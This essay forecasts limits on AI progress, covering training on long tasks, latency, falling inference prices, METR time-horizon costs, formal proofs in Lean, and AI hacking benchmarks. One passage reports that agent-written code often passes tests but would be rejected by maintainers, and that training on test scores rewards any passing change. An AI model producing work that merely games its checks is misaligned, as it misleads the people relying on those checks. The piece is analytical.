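Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks to isolate the effect of length. The tasks had the same rules and needed the same kind of reasoning, and differed only in how many actions they required. The researchers used Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

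Task length alone made training unstable. A model rarely completes a long task by trial and error. If it gets each action right 90% of the time, it completes 35% of 10-action tasks but only 0.5% of 50-action tasks. Training also doesn't identify which action caused a failure, so when one wrong move out of 50 ruins a Sudoku, it discourages the 49 correct moves as well.

Kim, Cho and colleagues addressed the problem by shortening the sequence of decisions the model had to handle at once, which they call horizon reduction. They let the model bundle several actions into one, such as filling in three cells at once, or gave it subgoals. Training became more stable, and the models often solved longer versions of the puzzles without further training. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a machine-written summary of the study, models trained on Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells could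 solve some with 45, but still struggled with puzzles that needed a solving technique they hadn't been trained on.

Other research supports the remedy. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of long tasks, that the number of attempts needed to train directly on the full length grows exponentially with that length, and that starting on short tasks avoids this. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent that got worse when its developers allowed it 75 rounds of tool use from the start. Starting with a lower limit and raising it as the agent improved worked better.

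But shortening can go too far. *LexiHorizon* (2026) halved the text its search agent could work with, and the share of valid answers fell from almost 100% to 67%. In *StructRL* (2026), a study of robot tasks, splitting each task into about 52 parts instead of five lowered success by 10 to 17 points. Grading the parts separately also takes time. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) reports that separate grading made training steps up to 2.4 times as long on short tasks. On a long task, though, steps took 11% less time because the model could retry from the point where it went wrong instead of starting again.

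A different training method may work better on long tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the noise in each update grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made random changes to all of a model's parameters, scored each altered model on whole tasks and moved the original toward the changes that scored best. The two methods performed about equally on Sudokus that needed 5 or 10 moves, but the new one was 12.5% ahead at 15 moves. The test used a small model and only 32 puzzles of each length, so the result is an early sign at best.

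These remedies mainly help with tasks that require many actions. They help with slow feedback only if someone can find an early result that predicts the final one.

### Delay in use

A model writes its tokens one after another. At 100 tokens a second, ten million successive tokens take about 28 hours. If the longest tasks need ten times as many tokens each year, then a year later they would take almost 12 days at the same speed.

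Parallel agents can shorten the part of a job that divides into independent pieces:

total time = time for work that must happen in order + time for the rest / number of agents

Suppose that two million of the ten million tokens have to come in order. Ten agents would finish in 7.8 hours and 100 agents in 5.8, but no number of agents could finish in less than 5.6. Agents can easily split up the work of searching a thousand documents or testing a hundred possible fixes, but adding agents helps little when a bug appears only after someone has fixed another. Agents also have to wait for people to reply and for slow programs to finish.

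Making many attempts in parallel isn't always a substitute for longer thinking either. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that larger models could carry out more turns, while sequential thinking let a model do more within a single turn. Greater accuracy can also save time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one, so a model that made no mistakes would finish such a task about four times as fast, even if it generated text at the same speed.

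For some uses, even one second is too long. A model that generates 100 tokens a second takes five seconds to reason for 500 tokens. In that time, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres. Emergency braking, balancing a robot, high-speed trading and blocking harmful network traffic all need a response within milliseconds. Live interpreting allows a little longer, but listeners soon notice a pause.

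A slow model can still help by preparing. It could spend a night writing and testing a trading program that then reacts in microseconds, or train a small, fast model to imitate the slow one. This works when the model can anticipate the situations that will arise, but less well when each case needs fresh thought, as when a negotiator makes an unexpected offer.

### Finding the delay that applies

The limit on training steps affects every capability that depends on larger training runs, so it can't explain why one skill lags behind the rest. A forecaster needs to consider it only if the largest runs are approaching 10^28 FLOP.

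The check for slow feedback is to divide nine months by the time it takes to score an attempt, using the quickest score that reliably predicts the final result. The check for delay in use is to estimate the longest chain of tokens that must be generated in order, divide it by the model's speed, add any waiting time, and compare the total with the time the user can allow. The figures below are illustrative.

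| Capability | Time to score an attempt | Time needed in use | Time allowed | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a legal citation | seconds | 20 seconds | an hour | none |
| Interpreting live speech | minutes | 3 seconds | 1 second | use |
| Designing a shop's loyalty scheme | six months | 5 hours | two weeks | feedback |

Faster chips would help the interpreter but not the shop, where a nine-month run has time for only one complete round. If purchases in the first week predicted purchases over six months, the developer could score each scheme after a week and fit in 38 rounds.

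## Fifth step: working out the cost of a finished task

A model that can do a task quickly enough may still cost too much to use. To tell whether cost will hold a capability back, a forecaster has to track two prices separately. The price of a fixed capability, such as scoring 75% on a particular exam, falls quickly, while the price of the newest capability can rise because the best models often do far more work on each task.

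### The price of a fixed capability

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, which means the price fell roughly 80-fold a year. Roodman and Bye found that this is typical of a new capability, with prices dropping 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A forecast that applies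 the 13-fold rate to one capability for five years will therefore underestimate its price.

One reader of the article objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices may understate costs. Even if companies were selling at half their cost, charging the full cost would undo only about three months of a 13-fold yearly fall in prices.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a slower rate of 5- to 10-fold a year. They counted the tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest token prices on offer at the time, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

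log(price) = b0 + b1 × log(s / (1 − s)) + b2 × t

Here s is the model's score and t is time in years. The coefficient b2 gives the yearly change in price among models with equal scores. With natural logarithms, a b2 of −1.67 means the price falls 5.3-fold a year. For their main estimates, the researchers left out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a sensible buyer would ignore such a model.

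| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A value below 1 would be a price rise, so the programming data, with only 13 points, don't even establish that prices fell.

The researchers also estimated how much of the fall came from better algorithms. Any company can run an open-weight model, so competition leaves little profit in its price. Prices for these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Cheaper chips explain a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of roughly 3 for better algorithms.

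An older estimate from Epoch AI had prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It used the price per token, which makes reasoning models look cheaper than they are because they write many more tokens for each answer.

### The price of the newest capability

While the cost of reaching a given score fell, the cost of running the top-scoring model on the same three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

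Progress depends more on higher spending in some subjects than in others. On GPQA Diamond, which tests science, holding the price constant cut the yearly improvement roughly in half, from 1.30 to 0.68 on the researchers' log-odds scale. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the improvement fell only from 2.6 to 2.2. A buyer with a fixed budget would have seen most of the progress in mathematics but only about half of the progress in science.

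*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and finds a less encouraging trend across the whole market. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

The quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the models' ranking hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price change shifted by 0.49 log points. Even if that whole shift were towards a steeper fall, prices would fall only 3.4-fold a year. The 13-fold estimate is probably higher because it tracks a different kind of buyer. Someone who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach a fixed benchmark score saves a lot, while someone who keeps moving to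 newer models that use longer reasoning may save nothing.

For forecasting, a price limit that comes only from the cost of running the model is a delay:

years of delay = ln(current cost / highest acceptable cost) / ln(yearly fall)

| Current cost compared with what the buyer will pay | Price falls 2.1-fold a year | 5-fold | 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 18 months | 8 months | 5 months |
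| 10 times as much | 38 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| 100 times as much | 76 months | 34 months | 22 months |

The 5-fold column is a reasonable starting point for most skills, and the other columns give a range. A slower rate is more suitable for a skill far from any common benchmark, because developers have less reason to make small, cheap models good at it.

### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

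METR's time horizons don't account for cost. If spending has grown faster than the horizon, AI could be getting less competitive with human workers even as the horizon lengthens. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) compares the growth of spending with the growth of the horizon. Ord's "hourly cost" is the model's cost for a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task.

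He worked from a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the money it may spend per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so every constant hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. The line for human software engineers is at about $120 an hour. The models' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, and Ord marked two points on each:

- The sweet spot is where the curve touches the lowest line of constant hourly cost. This is the cheapest rate the model ever reaches. Up to this point, doubling the budget more than doubles the time horizon, and beyond it the returns diminish.
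- The saturation point is where the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that 10% more money buys only a 1% longer horizon. The choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary, as Ord says, but some such rule is necessary because METR ran some models much further along the flat part than others.

At the sweet spot, hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Near the top of the curves, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350, almost three times the human rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A 45-minute task therefore cost about $10 in total and a two-hour task about $240, which is about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long.

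Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend, and that practical use would fall further behind it. He warned against relying on the comparison with human wages, because METR had estimated the prices for o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an expensive model. The chart also covered few models.

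### Why dividing a budget by a horizon gives too high a figure

In 2026, a critic replied to Ord using METR's records of individual runs, which show how many tokens each attempt used. The critic multiplied the tokens by their price to get the cost of each attempt, then divided that by the human cost of the same task to get a cost ratio. For successful attempts at tasks close to each model's time horizon, the typical cost ratio was about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew.

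The two answers differ so much mainly because Ord's calculation applies the same budget limit to every task, long or short. Raising the limit lets the model finish a few tasks much longer than its time horizon, which increases the fitted horizon. The calculation then divides the price of the longest tasks by the length of a mid-range task.

Suppose a model completes 1.5-hour tasks for $2 each and some six-hour tasks for $30 each (invented figures). It spends $1.33 an hour on the short tasks and $5 an hour on the long ones. With a limit of $30 per task, its measured time horizon is two hours. Dividing $30 by two hours gives $15 an hour, which isn't the rate for any task it did.

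The same thing happened with GPT-5. Once the limit passed $10, its horizon improved mostly because of tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Its successful attempts at one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29. Across the models in METR's data, the budget method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for tasks near the horizon. An error that varies this much between models can also create a false trend or hide a real one.

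### What the low figures leave out

The 3% figure is also biased, because it covers only successes. If a model solves the cheap half of its tasks and fails the expensive half, the average cost of its successes will be low however much the other half would cost. Including failed attempts raised the medians for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but made little difference for most other models. Even then, the cost of a failed attempt doesn't show how much a success would have cost.

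A further calculation largely avoids this problem. It defines an affordable time horizon as the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost within the limit, given success) ≥ 50%

Expensive successes now count as failures, as do tasks the model abandons. With no limit on cost, this horizon doubled about every three months. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the doubling time was still between 3.0 and 3.3 months, so a few expensive runs can't explain the trend.

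The prices are also averages that assume equal numbers of input and output tokens, and METR used different software to run different models. To hide a steep rise, these faults would have to change costs by a large multiple, and by more for some generations than others. A larger omission for practical purposes is the cost of having a person explain the task or check the work, which the 3% excludes because programs mark METR's tasks automatically.

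The reply has better evidence on the trend because it uses the cost of actual attempts and more recent models. Ord's concern still applies to records that depend on very high spending on one problem. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains the difference between these cases. If a task takes a person twice as long and running a model on it costs twice as much, the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same, and progress can continue in this way. If performance improves only because the AI cost rises as a share of the human cost, the improvement must end when the AI costs as much as a person.

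In the second case, there is less room for progress than a 3% cost ratio suggests. Redwood Research gives an example in which a model needs eight times the computation to double its time horizon. Each doubling then raises the cost ratio fourfold, so a model that starts at 3% reaches human cost after about 2.5 doublings, when its horizon is nearly six times as long. At METR's recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, this one-time gain equals about nine months of progress.

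Total spending can't show which case applies. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. The researchers may be giving agents more tasks or bigger tasks, or having them do the same tasks in more expensive ways.

### Longer thinking or more training?

The dispute over hourly costs is partly about where recent gains came from. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once and can spread the cost over all its users, but pays for inference compute every time someone uses the model. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the gains have come from inference.

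In one of his comparisons, turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model raised its score on a set of hard mathematics problems by 34 percentage points. The model gained only 6 of these points when its reasoning stayed at the old length. The other 28 came from letting it reason for up to 30 times as long, which costs up to 30 times as much per answer.

Ord then compared the returns to each kind of spending, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times the inference compute, the score on AIME went from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the reinforcement learning, it went from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so half the slope means that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases:

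increase in reinforcement learning = (increase in inference compute)²

Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute therefore takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Later comparisons fit this pattern. Ord estimates that the steps from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5 each used ten times as much reinforcement learning and improved performance about as much as using three times as many tokens would.

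As with the catch-up described in the previous step, scaling up reinforcement learning was good value only while it was a tiny part of training. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes total training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, which no company could afford from that starting point. He concluded in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase might be worthwhile, but that developers would then have to rely on inference.

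Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Denain, agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, more thinking is often more cost-effective than more training. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. But it disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that the cost will persist.

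The 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points from charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. It also assumes that training methods stay the same. Denain points to a comparison at much smaller scale in which one method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of another. If the slope in OpenAI's chart doubled, 100 times the reinforcement learning would improve performance as much as 100 times the inference compute, which would remove the disadvantage.

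On persistence, Denain cites FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach the same score. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher token price, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. The decline can't continue forever, because very small models may never make good agents, and models that learn by imitating larger ones tend to be brittle outside the benchmarks.

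The evidence from 2026 favours Denain on the practical question. Most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP in total, a limit about ten times Ord's figure for pretraining alone in 2025. So reinforcement learning can't have grown anywhere near a million-fold, yet progress sped up. Ord's square rule may still be right for any fixed method, in which case better methods would explain the faster progress. A forecaster should treat the rule as a reason to expect trouble if algorithmic progress slows, and give it little weight while algorithms keep improving.

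### The cost of an accepted result

A buyer wants a result that is good enough to use, so the cost has to include checking and failed attempts:

cost per accepted result = (attempt + check) / success rate

GPT-5 costs $1.29 per attempt at a task that would take a person 1.5 hours. If a person paid $120 an hour spends 20 minutes checking each attempt, the check adds $40, for a total of $41.29. If half the attempts succeed, a finished task costs $41.29 / 0.5, or about $83. Paying the same person to do the whole task would cost $180.

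| Illustrative case | Attempt | Check | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person checks | $1.29 | $40 | $83 |
| Person checks, attempt 13 times cheaper | $0.10 | $40 | $80 |
| Program checks | $1.29 | $0.10 | $2.78 |
| Program checks, attempt 13 times cheaper | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.40 |

A year of falling prices saves the buyer $3 if a human does the check, while replacing the human check with an automatic one saves $80. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly called the cost of retries, checking and sign-off "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

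The formula assumes that failures cost as much as successes, that writing the instructions is free and that a failed attempt does no harm. It also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, which is often wrong. On a given METR task, a model usually succeeded every time or failed every time, so trying again may waste money. The buyer can make one attempt and give the task to a person if it fails. In the first case above, that costs $41.29 plus half of $180, or about $131, which is more than the formula's $83 but less than the $180 for a person alone. The formula still correctly shows whether to try the AI at all, because one attempt with a human fallback saves money exactly when the formula gives less than the human cost.

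Another assumption is that the check never misses a fault. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts one in ten of the failed attempts, and each of these costs $1,000 to fix later. About 9% of the accepted results are then faulty, and the average cost per accepted result rises from $83 to $166. A person's work has faults too, so the fair comparison is between this 9% and that person's error rate.

The success rate also has to come from work like the buyer's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, although two led its capabilities index. If only a fifth of attempts were acceptable, a finished task in the first case would cost $206, more than paying a person to do it.

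### Why long tasks can cost more than they save

The half-life model gives a simple estimate of how success falls as tasks get longer. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's time horizon. The table assumes that an attempt costs 3% of what a person would cost. It also assumes that a human check takes 25% of the time a person would need to do the task, which is an invented figure.

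| Length of task | Success rate | Cost with human check, compared with a person | Cost with free automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the horizon | 71% | 40% | 4% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 56% | 6% |
| 2 times the horizon | 25% | 112% | 12% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 448% | 48% |

AI saves money on tasks up to about 1.8 times its time horizon if a person checks the work, and up to about 5 times if the check is automatic. Making attempts 13 times cheaper raises these limits to 2.0 and 8.8 times the horizon. When people do the checking, a longer time horizon helps much more than a lower price. Doubling the horizon would raise the success rate in the $83 example from 50% to 71% and cut the cost to $58.

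The half-life model is probably too pessimistic about very long tasks. It predicts that an AI with a 12-hour time horizon will have 80% success on tasks of about four hours. METR's figures from May 2026 put the 80% mark at only an hour and a half, so real success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer. An S-shaped curve through METR's two figures gives 28% success at four times the horizon, where the half-life model gives 6%. At 28% success, the cost with a human check is about the same as a person's, instead of 448% of it. The difference arises partly because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and some very long ones may be easy for an AI.

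Splitting a long task can save even more. Under the half-life model, a task four times the horizon costs 448% of the human price if a person checks it only at the end. If the buyer divides it into eight equal parts, each half a horizon long, and has someone check each part before the next begins, the whole task costs about 40% of the human price. This works only if the checker can recognise a mistake in an early part. A programmer can test one component before building the next, but an executive may not know that the first part of a business plan was wrong until the company has carried out the rest.

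## Mathematics, programming and hacking: skills a computer can check

AI has improved fastest at proving theorems, writing programs and breaking into software. A computer can check at least part of the result in each case without human help. But a proof checker checks every step of a proof, while software tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, so the three skills will probably have different limits.

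### What a cheap check changes

A shortage of human text should barely slow progress in these skills, because models can generate their own practice and a computer can score it. Failed attempts also cost little when people don't have to be paid to check them.

Checking every step also keeps errors from accumulating. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If a model got each one right 99.9% of the time and nothing checked them, the chance of getting them all right would be less than one in six trillion. With a checker, the model would have to redo only about 30 of them.

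These advantages may not carry over to other work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about skills that a computer can't check.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The strongest results are proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can verify every step. Formalising a proof means translating it into such a language.

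| Result | Kind of work | Time | Lines of Lean | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | formalising a known proof | 11 days | 13 million | 6 billion |
| Classification of finite simple groups | formalising a known proof | 24 days | 43.1 million | |
| Navier–Stokes problem | new proof | 88 hours, plus 17 to formalise it | | 130 billion |
| Riemann hypothesis | new proof | | 17 million | |

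Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of his proof in Lean. People occasionally commented on priorities, but Anthropic reports that they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The successful attempt used a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so the agents could see what to prove next and work on many parts at once.

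The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to formalise all of it. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that during this work they found a flaw in a published argument for a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and took another route. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though its proof was wrong.

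*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that 15 people spent six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification. In 2026 a team based largely at Tsinghua University used AI to formalise that theorem and three others in about seven months. The longest chain in its network of 30,298 statements had 458 layers, each depending on the one before. With an average of 66 statements per layer, many agents could work side by side, and running tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast. The need to do some steps in order is therefore unlikely to limit formalisation soon.

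The other two results settled open questions. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity (a point where the equations stop giving finite answers) in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In November, according to Williams, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution.

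On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

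The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day. Their checks show what it takes to trust 17 million lines that nobody has read:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
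3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered with the check. By contrast, mathematicians took two months to find a serious gap in the 1993 version of Wiles's proof, and Wiles needed another year to repair it.

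### What could still slow mathematics

Computation per problem is the easiest limit to estimate. OpenAI's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price, although OpenAI used an internal model whose cost is unknown. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens written for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The six billion for Fermat would cost $300,000, though Anthropic used a different model. These figures exclude the cost of the text the agents read.

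A leading developer can easily afford a hundred efforts like the one on Navier–Stokes. They would cost $650 million, about 6.5% of what Anthropic spent on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most mathematics departments could not pay for even one. Smaller projects already cost much less. In a test at Anthropic, agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

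Costs could still limit progress on the hardest problems. If the hardest problem within reach takes ten times as much work each year, in line with the growth in METR's time horizons, while the price of a given result falls fivefold a year, the cost of solving the hardest problem doubles each year, from $6.5 million in 2026 to about $100 million in 2030. A developer might pay that once for a famous result but would not pay it for hundreds, and OpenAI released 706 results in a single month in 2026. The computation needed per problem is therefore most likely to be what limits new proofs, probably between 2029 and 2032, when chips and money may also be growing more slowly. This forecast is wrong if the hardest proofs of 2028 still cost less than $6.5 million at that year's list prices.

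The range is wide because past forecasts about AI and mathematics have been inaccurate. Williams notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026.

Choosing good questions is harder to automate. A checker can confirm that a proof matches a statement, but not that the statement is worth proving. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the $1 million prize only through a controversial loophole. Any uses in engineering may be years away, if they come at all, according to Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*

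Knowing which problems current models can probably solve also saves money. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. If a rumour raises the chance that current models can solve a problem from 5% to 50% (invented figures), the expected cost per solution falls tenfold. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can be enough for someone else's agents to find it.

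AI can already produce proofs faster than people can understand them. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran past 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A mathematician reading ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 100 years to finish it. Mathematicians valued the problem largely because they expected a solution to require new ideas, and nobody can yet tell whether this proof contains any that are useful elsewhere.

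In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, takes a similar view of Anthropic's result. He says we learn nothing about mathematics from it, but he considers it a big step for formalisation. He expects the same methods to expose errors in published work and reduce referees' workload.

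Whether this gap slows AI depends on who has to use the proofs. AI agents can build on a Lean theorem without understanding why it is true, so they could go on proving theorems that no person can follow. People who want new methods for physics or engineering will have to wait for an explanation. The delay may be short, because mathematicians are also studying a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, they will have a proof of the same result that is less than 1/200 as long as Alpöge's attempted write-up.

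### Programs that pass tests and programs people accept

A proof checker verifies a whole claim, but tests only sample what a program does. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, 100 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. Tests also rarely detect code that is needlessly complicated, duplicates something already in the project or ignores the project's conventions. All of these problems matter to the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and have to live with them for years.

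In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed code changes that AI agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025 and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. On that basis, a model that scores 60% on the tests would produce an acceptable change only about 30% of the time.

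METR doesn't interpret this as a fundamental limit on ability, because the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. If one round of comments let them fix half of the rejected changes (a hypothetical figure), maintainers would accept three-quarters of the changes that passed the tests.

In FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, an agent gets a real issue from an open-source project, and its change has to pass hidden tests and meet criteria that a maintainer wrote (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). These cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report 81% fewer false positives (bad changes that the scoring accepts) than on an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

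Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. The difference between this score and one on SWE-bench doesn't measure a quality gap, because the tasks differ in difficulty. METR's comparison is better evidence of the gap because METR judged the same changes both ways, but it covers older models.

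These results suggest that automatic scoring overstates ability most where the score leaves out something the user wants. Training on such a score can widen the gap between score and ability, because it rewards any change that passes. But FrontierCode shows that people can turn much of a maintainer's judgement into written criteria, which developers can also use in training. The hardest part to score is whether a design will still be easy to change a year later, because that takes a year to find out, and by then nobody can be sure which early decision caused a problem.

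A shortage of reliable judgements about quality is therefore the most likely limit on AI's ability to write code that maintainers accept, and it could slow progress between 2027 and 2029. The evidence for these dates is weak, since one score on a new benchmark can't establish a trend. A blind trial in 2028 would be a good test of the forecast. If maintainers of large projects accept unedited AI changes as often as those of experienced colleagues, and the code is no harder to maintain a year later, the shortage did not hold back progress. Programming that only has to pass tests doesn't depend on these judgements, so AI can probably keep improving at it quickly until AI developers run short of computation for long tasks, perhaps around 2029 or 2030.

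### Hacking: finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. A computer can easily check an exploit by testing whether it gives the attacker forbidden access. A search for flaws is harder to score, because testers can confirm the flaws a model reports but seldom know how many it missed.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. It combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had shown the two models level, partly because testers used an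 unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because several benchmarks were nearly saturated. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up, at a time when AI cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly.

One of the benchmarks, ExploitGym, contains 898 real flaws, but its makers estimate that an attacker could use only 60% to 70% of them to take full control. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that levelled off at 60% would already have reached 92% of that maximum, even though it would appear to have plenty of room to improve.

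The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. The number of serious flaws made public at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a programme that gave participants up to $100 million in credits to search their software. Participants might have found many of the same flaws by spending that much on earlier models. Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage is more that the model raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter, which saves people time.

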